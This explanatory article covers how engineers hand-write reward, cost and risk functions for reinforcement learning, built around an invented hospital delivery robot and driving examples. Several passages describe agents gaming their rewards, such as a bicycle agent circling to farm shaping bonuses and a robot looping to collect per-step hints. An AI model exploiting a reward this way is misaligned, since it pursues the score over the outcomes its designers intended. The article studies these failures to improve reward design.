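# Hand-designed cost and risk functions in reinforcement learning, and their limits in representing human values

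## What reward, cost and risk functions are

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring in a high total of some numerical signal, the reward. Researchers have trained programs this way to play Go, chess and poker and to manage the cooling of data centres, and AI companies use it to fine-tune language models. The learning algorithm takes the reward as given. Somebody has to supply it, and in many applications an engineer writes it by hand, as a formula: so much for finishing the task, less a charge for time, energy, damage or danger. (The main alternative is to fit the formula to human judgements, which gives a learned reward model.)

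Writing such a formula is harder than it looks, and the teaching literature covers it only briefly. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, found only four paragraphs on how to do it in Sutton and Barto's standard textbook. If an engineer gets the formula wrong, the system can learn something nobody intended. A deeper worry is that no fixed formula of this kind can represent everything the people around the system care about. Stating either problem exactly requires a few terms.

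### States, actions and returns

A robot that carries medicines from a hospital pharmacy to a ward can serve as an example. The robot and its numbers are invented.

The robot's *state* at any moment might include its position and the positions of the people near it. Its *actions* are the things it can do, such as moving forward, turning or waiting. A *policy* is the rule an agent (here, the robot's control program) uses to choose actions in each state. The rule may include chance, so the agent may choose different actions in the same state. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one complete run. These terms also apply to very different tasks. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, give the example of a board game, where the state is the position on the board and an action is a legal move.

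The *reward function* gives the agent a number for each step. The number can depend on the state before the step, the action, and the state after it. Adding up the rewards along a trajectory gives the *return*, and the agent's task is to find a policy π whose return is as high as possible on average:

J(π) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here E is the expected value, meaning the average over possible random outcomes, and γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 10 counts for about 8.2 now if it is twenty steps ahead, and about 5.5 if it is sixty steps ahead. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the usual reasons for discounting. It keeps the sum finite when a task never ends, and it sets how much future rewards count relative to immediate ones. One can also interpret discounting as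 a constant chance, at every step, that the run ends and no more reward arrives.

The robot's trips end, so its return can be an undiscounted sum, with γ = 1. Knox and colleagues consider this the correct way to state such a task, although nearly all the self-driving papers they reviewed used discounting because it helps the learning algorithm.

Now for the robot's rewards. A delivery earns 10. Each step costs 0.05. A collision with a person or a trolley costs c, a number the designer has yet to choose. There are two ways to the ward. The long route runs through service corridors, takes 60 steps and has a probability of 0.001 of a collision. The short cut crosses a waiting room, takes 20 steps and has a collision probability of 0.02. A trip has at most one collision, and a collision does not prevent the delivery. The robot can also stay parked, which takes no steps and earns nothing. The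 expected returns are then:

- long route: 10 − 60 × 0.05 − 0.001c = 7 − 0.001c
- short cut: 10 − 20 × 0.05 − 0.02c = 9 − 0.02c
- staying put: 0

If the designer sets c at 10, the long route is worth 6.99 and the short cut 8.8, so a robot that learns well will cross the waiting room. If the designer sets c at 200, with the same building and the same patients, the long route is worth 6.8 and the short cut 5, so the robot will go round.

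### Costs, and the same quantities under other names

A cost is a reward with the sign reversed. The expected discounted sum of costs is the negative of the expected discounted sum of rewards, so a policy that minimizes expected discounted cost also maximizes expected discounted reward (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026, *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*).

The two vocabularies come from two research traditions. Control theory, the engineering discipline behind autopilots and industrial regulators, usually starts from a target state that the system should reach and hold. The cost is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. In the best-known textbook case, the linear quadratic regulator, the cost at each step is a weighted sum of the squared distance from the target and the squared control effort. With a single state variable s, measured from the target, and a single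 control a, the cost is q × s² + r × a², where the designer picks q and r. Raising q relative to r makes the controller correct errors more strongly but use more energy, and lowering it saves energy but allows more drift. Even in this simple hand-designed cost function, the weights reflect the designer's judgement about what matters more.

Other fields use still other terms. The table draws on a comparison by Knox and colleagues and on a glossary that Bertsekas (2018) compiled in *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* for readers who know only one of the two traditions.

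| Quantity | Reinforcement learning | Control theory | Utility theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever or whatever chooses | agent | controller | decision maker |
| What it acts on | environment | system | — |
| What it chooses | action | control | — |
| Score of one step | reward | cost × −1 | — |
| Score of one trajectory | return | cost × −1 | utility |
| Average score of a policy | expected return | expected cost × −1 | expected utility |
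| Aim | maximize | minimize | maximize |

The last column has gaps because utility theory, the branch of decision theory that deals with choice under uncertainty, scores whole outcomes and has no standard word for the score of a single step.

The word "cost" also has a narrower use, and it is the more common one where engineers write penalties by hand. In control theory the cost is the entire score turned upside down. In the narrower use, a *cost function* measures one unwanted thing at each step, and the designer subtracts several of them from a reward for the task:

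reward = task reward − w₁ × cost₁ − w₂ × cost₂ − …

Each w is a *penalty weight*. The robot has two cost functions. The first equals 1 at every step and has a weight of 0.05. The second equals 1 when the robot hits something and 0 otherwise, and has a weight of c.

### Risk functions

The short cut's charge of 0.02c, like everything so far, is based on an average, so a 2% chance of losing c counts the same as a certain loss of 0.02c. People often don't judge danger this way. A *risk function* measures how bad the possible outcomes are using more than their average. A common choice is the mean of the worst 5% of outcomes.

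Suppose c is 50. On the short cut, 98 trips in 100 return 9 and the other two return −41, for an average of 8. The long route averages 6.95, so the short cut has the higher expected return. But the mean over the worst 5% of trips is −11 for the short cut and 6 for the long route, where only one in fifty of those trips involves a collision. A designer who wants to avoid bad outcomes can use a figure like this in place of the average, or deduct a penalty that depends on it. The robot then takes the long route, whereas maximizing expected return with the same collision penalty would send it through the waiting room.

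### Different things that go by the name of penalty

The word "penalty" covers at least three devices, which are easy to confuse because two of them look identical in the formula.

People dislike the outcomes of a collision, such as someone getting hurt or a tray of medicines ending up on the floor. The collision penalty represents how bad such an outcome is.

Now suppose that the designer also deducts 0.01 whenever the robot moves away from the ward. Moving away isn't bad in itself, but an untrained robot wanders for a long time before its first delivery, and the deduction gives the robot earlier feedback on whether it is heading the right way. This is *reward shaping*, which adds extra reward to speed up learning, on top of the reward that specifies the task. The designer intends the extra reward only as a means, but an agent that maximizes its total reward pursues it as if it were an end,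 a confusion named in the title of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025). According to Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, shaping terms tend to encode the designer's beliefs about how to do a task, when the reward should specify which results are wanted. One family of shaping terms, potential-based shaping, provably leaves the best policies unchanged, but most shaping terms have no such guarantee.

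How can one tell a charge from a hint, if both are just negative numbers? Knox and colleagues offer a test that I find no better version of in the rest of the literature

A term that measures something people care about and a term that only hints at how to behave have different effects when an optimizer pushes hard on them. If the first kind is weighted correctly, the optimizer may give up a little of one good to get more of another, but the total still improves by the designer's own standards. With a hint, the optimizer can collect more of the hinted-at behaviour while the real results get worse. For example, a driving program that loses points for changing lanes will hesitate to move over for a pedestrian who is acting unpredictably. Knox observes that most problems come with a single reward function that already includes the hints, so the distinction is often missing in practice.

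The remaining device is a limit, or *constraint*. The hospital might allow the robot at most one collision in 500 trips and tell the designer to make it as fast as possible within that limit. Always taking the short cut causes one collision in 50 trips, so it breaks the rule whatever the value of c. The robot can still trade collisions for saved time, but only up to the limit, whereas a penalty for each collision sets no fixed limit. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives the general form, which is to maximize one expected return while keeping others above set thresholds. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of states, actions and rewards.

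### What it means for a reward function to match someone's values

Any reward function, together with a discount factor, ranks trajectories from highest return to lowest. It also ranks *lotteries*, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each, by their expected return. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) bases its notion of reward alignment on these rankings. A reward function matches a person's values, over some range of outcomes, if it ranks those outcomes and the lotteries over them as the person does.

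The sizes of the returns matter as well as their order, because the sizes determine which gambles are acceptable. Muslimani and colleagues give the example of a car that can complete a drive safely (return 10), stay parked (0) or crash (−50). Almost anyone would agree with that order. A lottery with a 90% chance of the safe drive and a 10% chance of the crash has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which puts it above staying parked. Driving has the higher expected return until the chance of a crash reaches one in six. A person who would never get into a car with a one-in-ten chance of crashing would rather stay parked. Knox uses the same numbers to show that a reward function can agree with a person on every certain outcome and still be misaligned.

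Does a matching function always exist? The claim that one does, for anything we might call a goal, is known as the *reward hypothesis*, and it goes back to the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what has to be true of a person's preferences for it to hold. Four of their conditions are the classic ones of von Neumann and Morgenstern, the founders of modern utility theory:

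- Completeness: the person has a verdict on every pair of lotteries, where "equally good" counts as a verdict.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, then mixing each of them with the same chance of some third outcome leaves that verdict alone.
- Continuity: for any three outcomes in order, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

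Preferences that meet all four conditions have a *utility*, a number for each outcome such that better lotteries have higher expected value. This utility scores whole trajectories, and to break the score up into a reward for each step, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth condition. Adding the same step to the start of two different trajectories must shrink the difference in value between them by a factor that depends only on that step (or, without discounting, leave the difference unchanged). Roughly, what a step is worth cannot depend on what comes after it. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* leaves open whether real human values satisfy these conditions.

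It follows from the theorem that utilities for whole outcomes keep their meaning if one multiplies them all by a positive number or adds a constant to them all, but step-by-step rewards keep theirs only under the multiplication. Doubling every number in the robot's reward function doesn't change which behavior is best. But if one adds 0.1 to the reward for every step, each step adds 0.05 to the total instead of subtracting 0.05. The total for the long route rises to 13 − 0.001c and the total for the short cut to 11 − 0.02c, and the robot can score even higher by circling the corridors before it delivers anything.

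A match can also be partial. Muslimani and colleagues score how well a reward function's ranking agrees with a person's, on a scale from −1 (complete reversal) to 1 (identical order). They compare whole rankings because two reward functions can share a best policy but rank the rest differently. This difference matters for a system that is still learning, because it spends much of its time following policies that fall short of the best.

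Suppose the head nurse's ranking is the one that counts for the hospital robot, and she wants it to take the long route. A collision penalty of c = 200 gives the same ranking as hers, and c = 10 does not. But c = 200 also determines the robot's route in situations she hasn't been asked about. At night, when the waiting room is nearly empty, the short cut's collision probability might fall to 0.005. Its expected return would then rise to 9 − 0.005 × 200 = 8, against 6.8 for the long route. She might still prefer the long route, because the few people asleep in the chairs at that hour are the least able to get out of the robot's way. In that case, either 200 is the wrong penalty or the formula shouldn't use the same penalty for every collision.

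## Choosing what to charge for and writing the terms

The head nurse's objection to the short cut at night stems from the designer's early decision to count all collisions as the same. Before choosing penalty weights, the designer has to list the outcomes that matter, find a measurable quantity for each, write each quantity as a number per step that adds up to the right total over a trip, and combine the numbers into one reward. Mistakes in these early steps are hard to repair later because no weight can correct a term that measures the wrong thing.

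### From a list of outcomes to numbers per step

A reward function for driving may have to account for many outcomes. Knox and colleagues name eight: progress to the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on the world outside the car. The last includes effects on pedestrians, cyclists, people in other cars, the authority that maintains the roads, and the climate. Whose interests count, and how much, also varies with the manufacturer and the region, so a designer might ideally write many reward functions for the same car, or one that takes the context as an input.

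So far, the hospital robot is penalized only for steps and collisions. A designer who spent a few hours on the ward would probably add penalties for noise at night, blocked doorways, and medicines that arrive after the dose was due.

Few of these outcomes can be measured directly, so designers often use a quantity that is easier to measure. *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts two ways to make an underwater vehicle save energy. One bases the cost on the size of the controller's commands, and the other bases it on measured power. The same command can draw more or less power depending on the vehicle and the water, so a cost based on command size can miss much of the energy use it is meant to reduce.

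Official statistics can also be a poor source of terms. California's motor vehicle department has required companies that test self-driving cars to report miles per disengagement. A disengagement occurs when the automatic mode switches off or the safety driver takes over. Knox and colleagues object that the figure doesn't account for how difficult the roads were or how bad the averted accident would have been. A nervous safety driver can also lower miles per disengagement while raising miles per collision.

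Charges are added up over the steps of a trip, so time is easy to charge for. A charge of 1 per step gives the length of the trip. Outcomes that aren't sums over steps are harder. Suppose the damage to the medicines depends only on the hardest jolt of the trip. Charging for every jolt would give the wrong total, since ten gentle bumps could add up to as much as one violent one. The designer can instead store the hardest jolt so far as part of the state and charge only when a new jolt exceeds it, and only for the excess. Jolts of 2, 5 and 3 then produce charges of 2, 3 and 0, which add up to 5, the size of the hardest jolt.

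Rules about order and timing need the same kind of memory. If the robot must collect a signature before it hands over a controlled drug, you can't tell from its position at handover whether it has broken the rule. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) expresses such rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal notation with operators for "always", "eventually" and "until". A program compiles each rule into a small automaton that follows the run and issues a cost when the agent breaks the rule. Once the automaton's state is part of the agent's state, the cost depends only on the current step.

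The evidence that this makes agents safer is mixed. Zhang and colleagues report consistent reductions in violations. But in the simpler of their two test environments, plain training without rule costs had a wall-collision rate of 3.7%, against 4.3% and 4.7% for two versions of their method. With three training runs per method and error margins of two to three and a half points, these differences are too small to rank the methods. The technique does let designers write down terms that a formula over positions and speeds can't express.

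### The weighted sum and how it enters training

Designers usually combine the quantities in the weighted sum already introduced. In compact form, with Cᵢ for the i-th cost function and wᵢ for its penalty weight, it is:

R = R_task − Σ wᵢCᵢ

Because expected values add, the expected return splits the same way, into the expected task return minus the weighted sum of the expected total costs.

The split carries over to training. Many methods follow a *policy gradient*, which means that they adjust the policy's parameters θ (the internal numbers of a neural network, for instance) in the direction that raises the expected return. How strongly they push for or against an action depends on its *advantage*: how much better the return is, on average, after that action than after whatever the policy usually does in that state. With a weighted sum, the advantage is the reward advantage minus the weighted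 cost advantages. Leaving out discounting:

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ ∇log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ) × (A_task − Σ wᵢAᵢ) ]

Here, ∇ denotes the derivatives with respect to all the parameters, π_θ(aₜ|sₜ) is the probability the policy gives the action taken at step t, and Aᵢ is the extra amount of cost i that follows from the action.

At one stage of training, the robot picks each route half the time at the junction where the two divide. It delivers either way, so the task advantage is zero. The short cut takes 20 steps against an average of 40, so its advantage in the step cost is −20. Its collision probability of 0.02 is 0.0095 above the average of 0.0105. The total advantage of the short cut is therefore 0.05 × 20 − 0.0095c, or 1 − 0.0095c. This is 0.905 when c = 10, so training makes the short cut more frequent, and −0.9 when c = 200, so training makes it rarer. The sign changes at about c = 105, where the two routes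 have equal expected returns.

Zhang and colleagues and the underwater study both use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common policy-gradient algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. Both estimate the reward and cost advantages separately, then subtract the cost term from the reward term. This makes it easier to change a weight during training, because the separate estimates don't depend on the weights.

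A designer can also add a penalty to the *loss function*, the quantity that a training program reduces by adjusting the model's parameters. *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, an introduction from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes such an objective function as an expression that is large when the model performs badly and small when it performs well. The program normally reduces the loss by using its derivative with respect to the parameters, so a term added directly to the loss must be differentiable in them. One such term is the sum of the squared parameters, a common penalty for keeping a model simple.

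Adding the number of collisions in a batch of recorded trips directly to the loss has no effect on training, because the number is fixed once the trips are over and its derivative is zero. The same number can be used as a cost in the policy gradient, which differentiates the log probability of the actions and only multiplies the result by the cost. A reward term can therefore come from a bumper switch, a rule monitor or complaint forms.

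The two kinds of term also differ in reach. A charge in the reward counts against earlier actions that made it more likely, so the robot can learn at the pharmacy door to avoid a collision thirty steps later. A loss term computed from the policy's output in one state, such as a penalty on large motor commands, acts on the output in that state and takes no account of where the command leads. (In training language models, engineers put the penalty for diverging from an earlier model in either place.)

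### Three driving terms that would not come out right

A designer can mathematically use any cost function they can compute, but it may not measure what people care about. Knox and colleagues explored this problem by trying to write terms for three of their eight driving outcomes, and they finished none of them to their own satisfaction.

The progress term can give equal average scores to services that are not equally useful, though it looked like the easiest term to write. For each step, it is the distance left before the step minus the distance left after it, divided by the length of the whole route. (The published formula has the two distances the wrong way round.) Over a successful drive, the values add up to 1. A service that always stops halfway therefore averages 0.5, and so does one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Knox and colleagues would much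 rather use the second for their own commutes, and it is hard to imagine a passenger who wouldn't.

The hospital robot has the same problem if the designer sets the reward at 10 times the fraction of the route completed, instead of 10 for a delivery. Ignoring collisions, a robot that always abandons the medicines halfway along the long route scores 5 − 30 × 0.05 = 3.5 per trip. A robot that delivers on half its trips and stays parked otherwise also averages 0.5 × (10 − 3) = 3.5. If the robots are rewarded only on arrival, the first scores −1.5 and the second still averages 3.5, which is closer to what the designer wants.

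An arrival bonus suits medicine deliveries, because medicine left in a corridor is of no use. Knox and colleagues consider it too crude for passengers, since being dropped one street short is much better than being dropped in the middle of nowhere. They suspect that a drop-off is usually worst when it is far from both the start and the destination. The harm also depends on the errand, since a passenger going to a drugstore may need urgent medication or may want a snack. A car is unlikely to have this information unless passengers can choose to provide it.

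A designer could base the charge for breaking a traffic law on the legal penalty, but penalties include fines, hours lost to police and courts, and occasionally prison time, with no obvious way to convert between them. They also measure the burden on the offender and leave out the burden on everyone else, including the police. If the designer adds those other burdens, some may be counted twice, once here and once in the collision term. Someone also has to encode each region's traffic law. Temporal logic can help, and Zhang and colleagues give the British Highway Code as an example of rules that are awkward to write as inequalities over states and actions. Their method still needs a person to decide how heavily to penalize each violation.

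To illustrate passengers' experience, Knox and colleagues describe a driver who brakes later than the passenger would like. The car is never in danger, but the passenger spends an unpleasant second or two wondering whether the driver has seen the obstacle. A collision count would not include this. A satisfaction survey might, but people report their own experience with bias and won't fill in a form after every ride. Whether they use the service again can be observed, but that also depends on the fare and whether a bus is available. Knox and colleagues conclude that passengers' experience is too vaguely defined for anyone to be sure what to measure.

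### Terms that are missing and terms that overlap

If an outcome has no term in the reward function, it doesn't directly affect the reward. Knox and colleagues take this point from a 2016 paper on AI safety problems by Dario Amodei and others, and illustrate it with a car that is rewarded for progress but not for comfort. Such a car may accelerate and brake violently, because it gets no reward for driving smoothly.

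Leaving an outcome out of the reward is more extreme than giving it a low priority. If the robot's reward has no term for noise, saving a single step, worth 0.05, justifies any amount of noise outside any number of bedrooms. Even a weight that was too small would put some limit on that trade-off. Knox and colleagues compared ten published driving rewards with their list of eight outcomes and judged that each reward omitted at least one outcome, though they call the exercise highly subjective.

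The opposite mistake is to penalize the same harm twice. If a designer penalizes both collisions and vehicle repair costs, a crash that dents the bumper counts under both terms. Neither term is entirely redundant, because the collision penalty also covers injuries and the repair penalty also discourages driving that wears the vehicle out.

A small overlap between terms can change behaviour. Suppose the robot's collision penalty is 100, including 20 for damage to the robot. The short cut is then worth 9 − 2 = 7, slightly more than the long route at 6.9. If a colleague adds a repair term that penalises the same damage by another 20, the total penalty becomes 120. The short cut falls to 6.6 and the long route to 6.88, so the robot takes the long route. That may be the better route, but nobody deliberately chose the change. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm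 to people and animals, harm to other objects, and repairs to the vehicle, then dropping the repair part because the repair term already covers it.

Splitting the collision penalty would also help the head nurse. If the penalty were larger for hitting someone who can't step aside than for hitting someone who can, the robot could treat the waiting room differently at night. It would need a way to tell the two groups apart and a separate estimate of the risk to each.

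### Units, and cases where a sum is the wrong form

Seconds, joules and collisions can't be added directly. In a weighted sum, each weight converts one of these quantities into reward, at a certain amount per second, joule or collision. A weight therefore makes sense only together with the unit of its cost, which is easy to forget when the unit is "one step".

Suppose each of the robot's steps lasts a second, and an engineer later doubles the control rate so that each lasts half a second. The long route now takes 120 steps and the short cut 40. If the charge stays at 0.05 per step, the robot is charged twice as much per second. With c = 200, the long route is worth 10 − 6 − 0.2 = 3.8 and the short cut 10 − 2 − 4 = 4, so the robot goes back to cutting through the waiting room even though the collision penalty hasn't changed.

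Even with consistent units, designers have to justify the rates. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers set them by trial and error partly because they lack a principled way to compare unlike things. A designer can postpone the decision with *multi-objective reinforcement learning*, in which the program keeps the quantities separate while it learns and produces a set of policies to choose from later. This suits a quantity like fuel, whose price keeps changing, but someone still has to supply the weights before the car drives.

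Sometimes no weights are right because the outcomes don't combine by addition. Knox and colleagues mention a task in which success means reaching the destination without a collision, and anything else is failure. Let D be 1 if the robot reaches the destination and 0 otherwise, and let K be 1 if it collides and 0 otherwise. The score should be 1 when D = 1 and K = 0, and 0 in the other three cases. A weighted sum would have the form a × D − c × K. Colliding without reaching the destination must score 0, so c must be 0. Reaching the destination without colliding must score 1, so a must be 1. But then reaching the destination with a collision also scores 1, when it should score 0. Adding a constant doesn't help, because the score must be 0 when D and K are both 0, so the constant must be 0.

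A designer can fix this by making the combination its own term. If the term gives a reward of 1 on arrival only when the state contains no record of a collision, the reward is again a weighted sum. Shi and Knox defend linear rewards on similar grounds, citing early work by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell in which the quantities capture nonlinear relations and the sum stays simple. This is a fair defence of the linear form, but it depends on the designer choosing the right quantities. A designer who lists deliveries and collisions separately, and never considers how they interact, won't discover the problem by tuning weights.

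### Money as a common unit

If every term were in dollars, the terms would not need separate weights. Knox and colleagues propose a reward equal to the expected change in net profit across everyone affected by a drive. Outcomes with no market price would be valued at what people would pay for them. Designers already use money as the reward in stock trading and tax collection. Knox and colleagues knew of no one who had used it as the objective for a self-driving car, and were surprised by how many driving outcomes already had an official price.

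The cost of a death can be based on the *value of a statistical life*, which comes from what people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk of dying. If each of 100,000 people would pay 142 dollars to lower that risk by one in 100,000, together they would pay 14.2 million dollars, and one fewer of them would be expected to die. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in a version effective from March 2026, gives this 14.2 million figure for analyses with 2025 as their base year. The value was 9.1 million for 2012 and 11.6 million for 2020, the figure Knox and colleagues cite. The increases follow prices and real incomes. The department's *Economic Values Used in Analyses* also lists travel time among the things the department assigns a value to, so engineers could use published values for two of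 the most common driving terms instead of relying on their own judgment.

If the robot's rewards are in dollars, a delivery is worth 10 dollars and a step costs 5 cents. At the published value of 14.2 million dollars per life, if one collision in 10,000 killed somebody, deaths alone would add 14.2 million ÷ 10,000 = 1,420 dollars to c, and the robot would take the long route by day and by night. If the true rate were one in 200,000, deaths would add 71 dollars, which on its own is too little to keep the robot out of the waiting room even by day. The choice of c therefore still depends on the fatality rate, which the hospital doesn't know.

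The price is less certain than an official table suggests. A Federal Register (2026) notice from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission cites reviews of labour, product and housing markets that put the median American value at about 7 million dollars, and attributes most of the variation to income, the type of risk and the labour market. People with less money can pay less for safety, so a designer who followed individual willingness to pay would give a robot a smaller penalty for hitting a poor person than a rich one. A designer who uses an average for the sake of fairness is no longer following individual willingness to pay, which the method is based on. Adding up profit across everyone also hides who loses, because a hospital's savings can offset a patient's injury in the total even if the patient receives nothing.

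The notice describes an agency's attempt to vary the price by age. In April 2024 the Commission set the value for people under 18 at twice the adult value, or about $26 million. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026, objecting that the multiplier rested on a small number of studies, that none of them were about product safety, and that the value of a person's safety would halve on their 18th birthday. It also wanted to match other federal agencies, so the reversal wasn't purely about evidence. When the Environmental Protection Agency used a lower value for people over 65 in a 2003 analysis, the outcry was so strong that, according to two economists quoted in the notice, agencies have avoided the practice since.

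The same economists, Thomas Kniesner and W. Kip Viscusi, warn that an agency free to choose its multiplier can choose one that makes a rule look worthwhile. Designers of reward functions have the same freedom. If a head nurse wants the robot to keep away from sleeping patients, somebody can always raise the dollar value of a sleeping patient until it does, but that value then no longer justifies the robot's behavior.

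A cost function that values every life equally can capture part of her concern. Frail people are more likely to die if a robot knocks them over, so hitting them has a higher expected cost. But it doesn't capture the view that people who can't get out of the way have a special claim to be left in peace. For children, the Commission kept a single value in the calculation and, where it wanted to give them priority, did so openly as a separate policy decision.

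### Shi and Knox's procedure

Designers who express costs in money can use existing prices to set the weights. Shi and Knox's framework of August 2026 instead gets the weights by asking a person, and it also covers the earlier step of choosing the terms. It is intended for people with no training in reinforcement learning.

The designer starts by listing every objective of the task and asking why each one matters. For a trip by car, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" are both ways to save time. "Avoid tolls" is about money, while "drive safely" and "drive smoothly" lead to fewer collisions and less discomfort. The designer stops asking when the answers no longer lead to a more basic objective. Each fundamental objective then needs one or more *outcome variables*, measurable stand-ins such as trip duration in seconds. If an objective has none, Shi and Knox advise breaking it into more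 concrete parts. If an agent could game a variable, they suggest using several, chosen so that gaming them all would require doing roughly what people wanted.

Some of their examples show how easily a proxy can fail. They suggest peak acceleration or jerk as a proxy for "minimize collisions". But an emergency stop that saves a pedestrian also produces a high peak, so a cost on either variable would penalize the car for avoiding a collision.

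A long list of variables takes a lot of work to measure and contains many overlaps, so the designer next chooses a subset. The designer draws a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it affects, assigns each variable a measurement cost, and marks the ones that the reward has to account for. A selection covers a variable if it includes that variable or covers all of its direct causes. A variable with no causes in the diagram is covered only if it is in the selection. The task is to find the selection that covers every marked variable at the lowest total measurement cost.

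For the hospital robot, suppose the diagram shows two causes of patients' distress, collisions and near misses. A survey to measure distress costs 10, a proximity sensor for near misses costs 2, and a bumper switch for collisions costs 1. Accounting for both distress and collisions would cost 11 with the survey and the switch, but only 3 with the sensor and the switch, which together record both causes of distress. The best choice is less obvious on a large diagram, but Shi and Knox prove that the problem is equivalent to finding a minimum cut in a network, the cheapest set of points that blocks every path from the sources to the marked variables. Standard algorithms solve that quickly.

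The mathematics is sound, but the result depends on an accurate diagram. If noise also distresses patients and the diagram omits that link, the easier-to-measure selection leaves noise out, whereas the survey might have caught its effect. Recording the causes also doesn't guarantee that a weighted sum of them reproduces the effect, because one near miss may be harmless and five in a row terrifying. Moving from effects to causes also brings the reward closer to specifying how the robot should behave, which Shi and Knox warn against.

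In the last step, the designer sets the weights by asking a person to compare made-up trips. Only the proportions between the weights matter, so if delivery is certain, the only unknown is how many extra steps are as bad as one collision. Suppose the designer is sure that the answer lies between 0 and 16,000. The designer first asks the nurse to choose between a trip with one collision and a collision-free trip that takes 8,000 steps longer. If she prefers the collision, the answer is below 8,000, and the next question uses 4,000. Ten questions narrow the range to about 16 steps. The robot's daytime route depends only on whether a collision is worse than about 2,105 extra steps, or 35 minutes at one second per step.

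With more terms, the possible weights fill a region in several dimensions, and each answer cuts away part of it. Shi and Knox choose each pair of trips so that the cut passes through the centre of what remains. The number of questions is proportional to n log κ, where n is the number of terms and κ rises with the precision required. They invent the trips because recorded ones would seldom give the right cut, and they can round the figures to make the comparison easier.

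The procedure assumes that a linear reward is adequate, that someone knows the causal relations, that every objective has a measurable stand-in, and that the person answers correctly and consistently. The last assumption deserves more scrutiny than it gets. Each question splits the weights that are still possible, and either answer leaves some of them, so the answers can never conflict. Shi and Knox present this as an advantage, but it also means that a mistaken answer goes unnoticed. If the nurse misreads the first question, the answer rules out the true weights, and later answers only narrow down the wrong ones. Occasionally repeating a question in different words would expose the error but make the procedure less efficient.

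Shi and Knox offer proofs and worked tables but no experiment or user trial. An older method, described by Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, has been tested with users. It lets a designer write a separate reward function for each training environment, which is easier than finding one that works in all of them. The method treats each function as evidence about the reward the designer intends. It assumes that the behaviour each function produces in its own environment probably scores well on the intended reward, and infers the weights that best explain all the functions together.

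In one study by Ratner and colleagues, 30 people recruited online used sliders to set reward weights for five small grid worlds. In another, people did the same for a robot arm working near a person and fragile objects. Across both studies, designing for one environment at a time took 51.4% less time on average than designing for all of them together. The gap between the resulting behaviour and the best achievable in new environments was also 69.8% smaller. The advantage was largest when each environment contained only some of the relevant features. In the grid-world study, the researchers needed a correct answer to score against, so they showed participants the desired behaviour and asked for a reward function that would produce it. Participants therefore had to translate a given goal into weights, but did not choose the goal.

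## Adding hints without changing what is optimal

An agent can fail to learn from a reward function with the right terms and weights because it never reaches the reward. Suppose the hospital robot begins training by moving at random, one square forward or back, in a straight corridor with a wall behind it. It needs about 60² = 3,600 steps on average to get 60 squares from the pharmacy, and a real building also has side corridors where it can get lost. Until its first delivery, it can learn only that each step carries a penalty of 0.05 and that collisions carry a larger one. Designers therefore use reward shaping, which adds hints such as a small reward for getting closer to the destination.

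### The bicycle that went in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it collected rewards on the part of each lap that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back. The passage is often quoted, for instance in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

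The same fault appears on a grid where the robot starts four squares from the ward, the discount factor is 0.99, a delivery earns 10, and there are no other charges. The designer adds a bonus of 1 for each step that brings the robot closer to the ward and nothing for other steps. Driving straight there earns 3.94 in discounted bonuses and 9.70 for the delivery, or 13.64 in all. Moving one square forward and one square back forever earns 1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 50.25. The delivery would have to be worth about 49 before the robot did better by finishing. Bringing back the charge of 0.05 per step would not help much, since each round trip would still gain 0.90.

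Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tried a bonus like this on two small navigation tasks. In each, the agent saw only nearby squares and had to find the single opening in a line of wall or lava. It earned a bonus whenever its straight-line distance to the goal shrank and lost nothing when the distance grew. The agent did not learn the task in any of the 20 training runs, and the resulting policies looped in almost every test.

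An agent can't farm a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone. The bonus can still change which trajectories earn the most reward, as *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out in a discussion of reward functions written by language models. Bonuses for every step are worse because they favour long trajectories and late finishes.

### Hints as differences in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of hint that avoids the problem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which is a rough score for how promising the state is. For a move from s to s′, the agent then receives an extra reward of

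F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Whatever potential the designer picks, the best policies with the hints are the best policies without them. To see why, add up the discounted hints along a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

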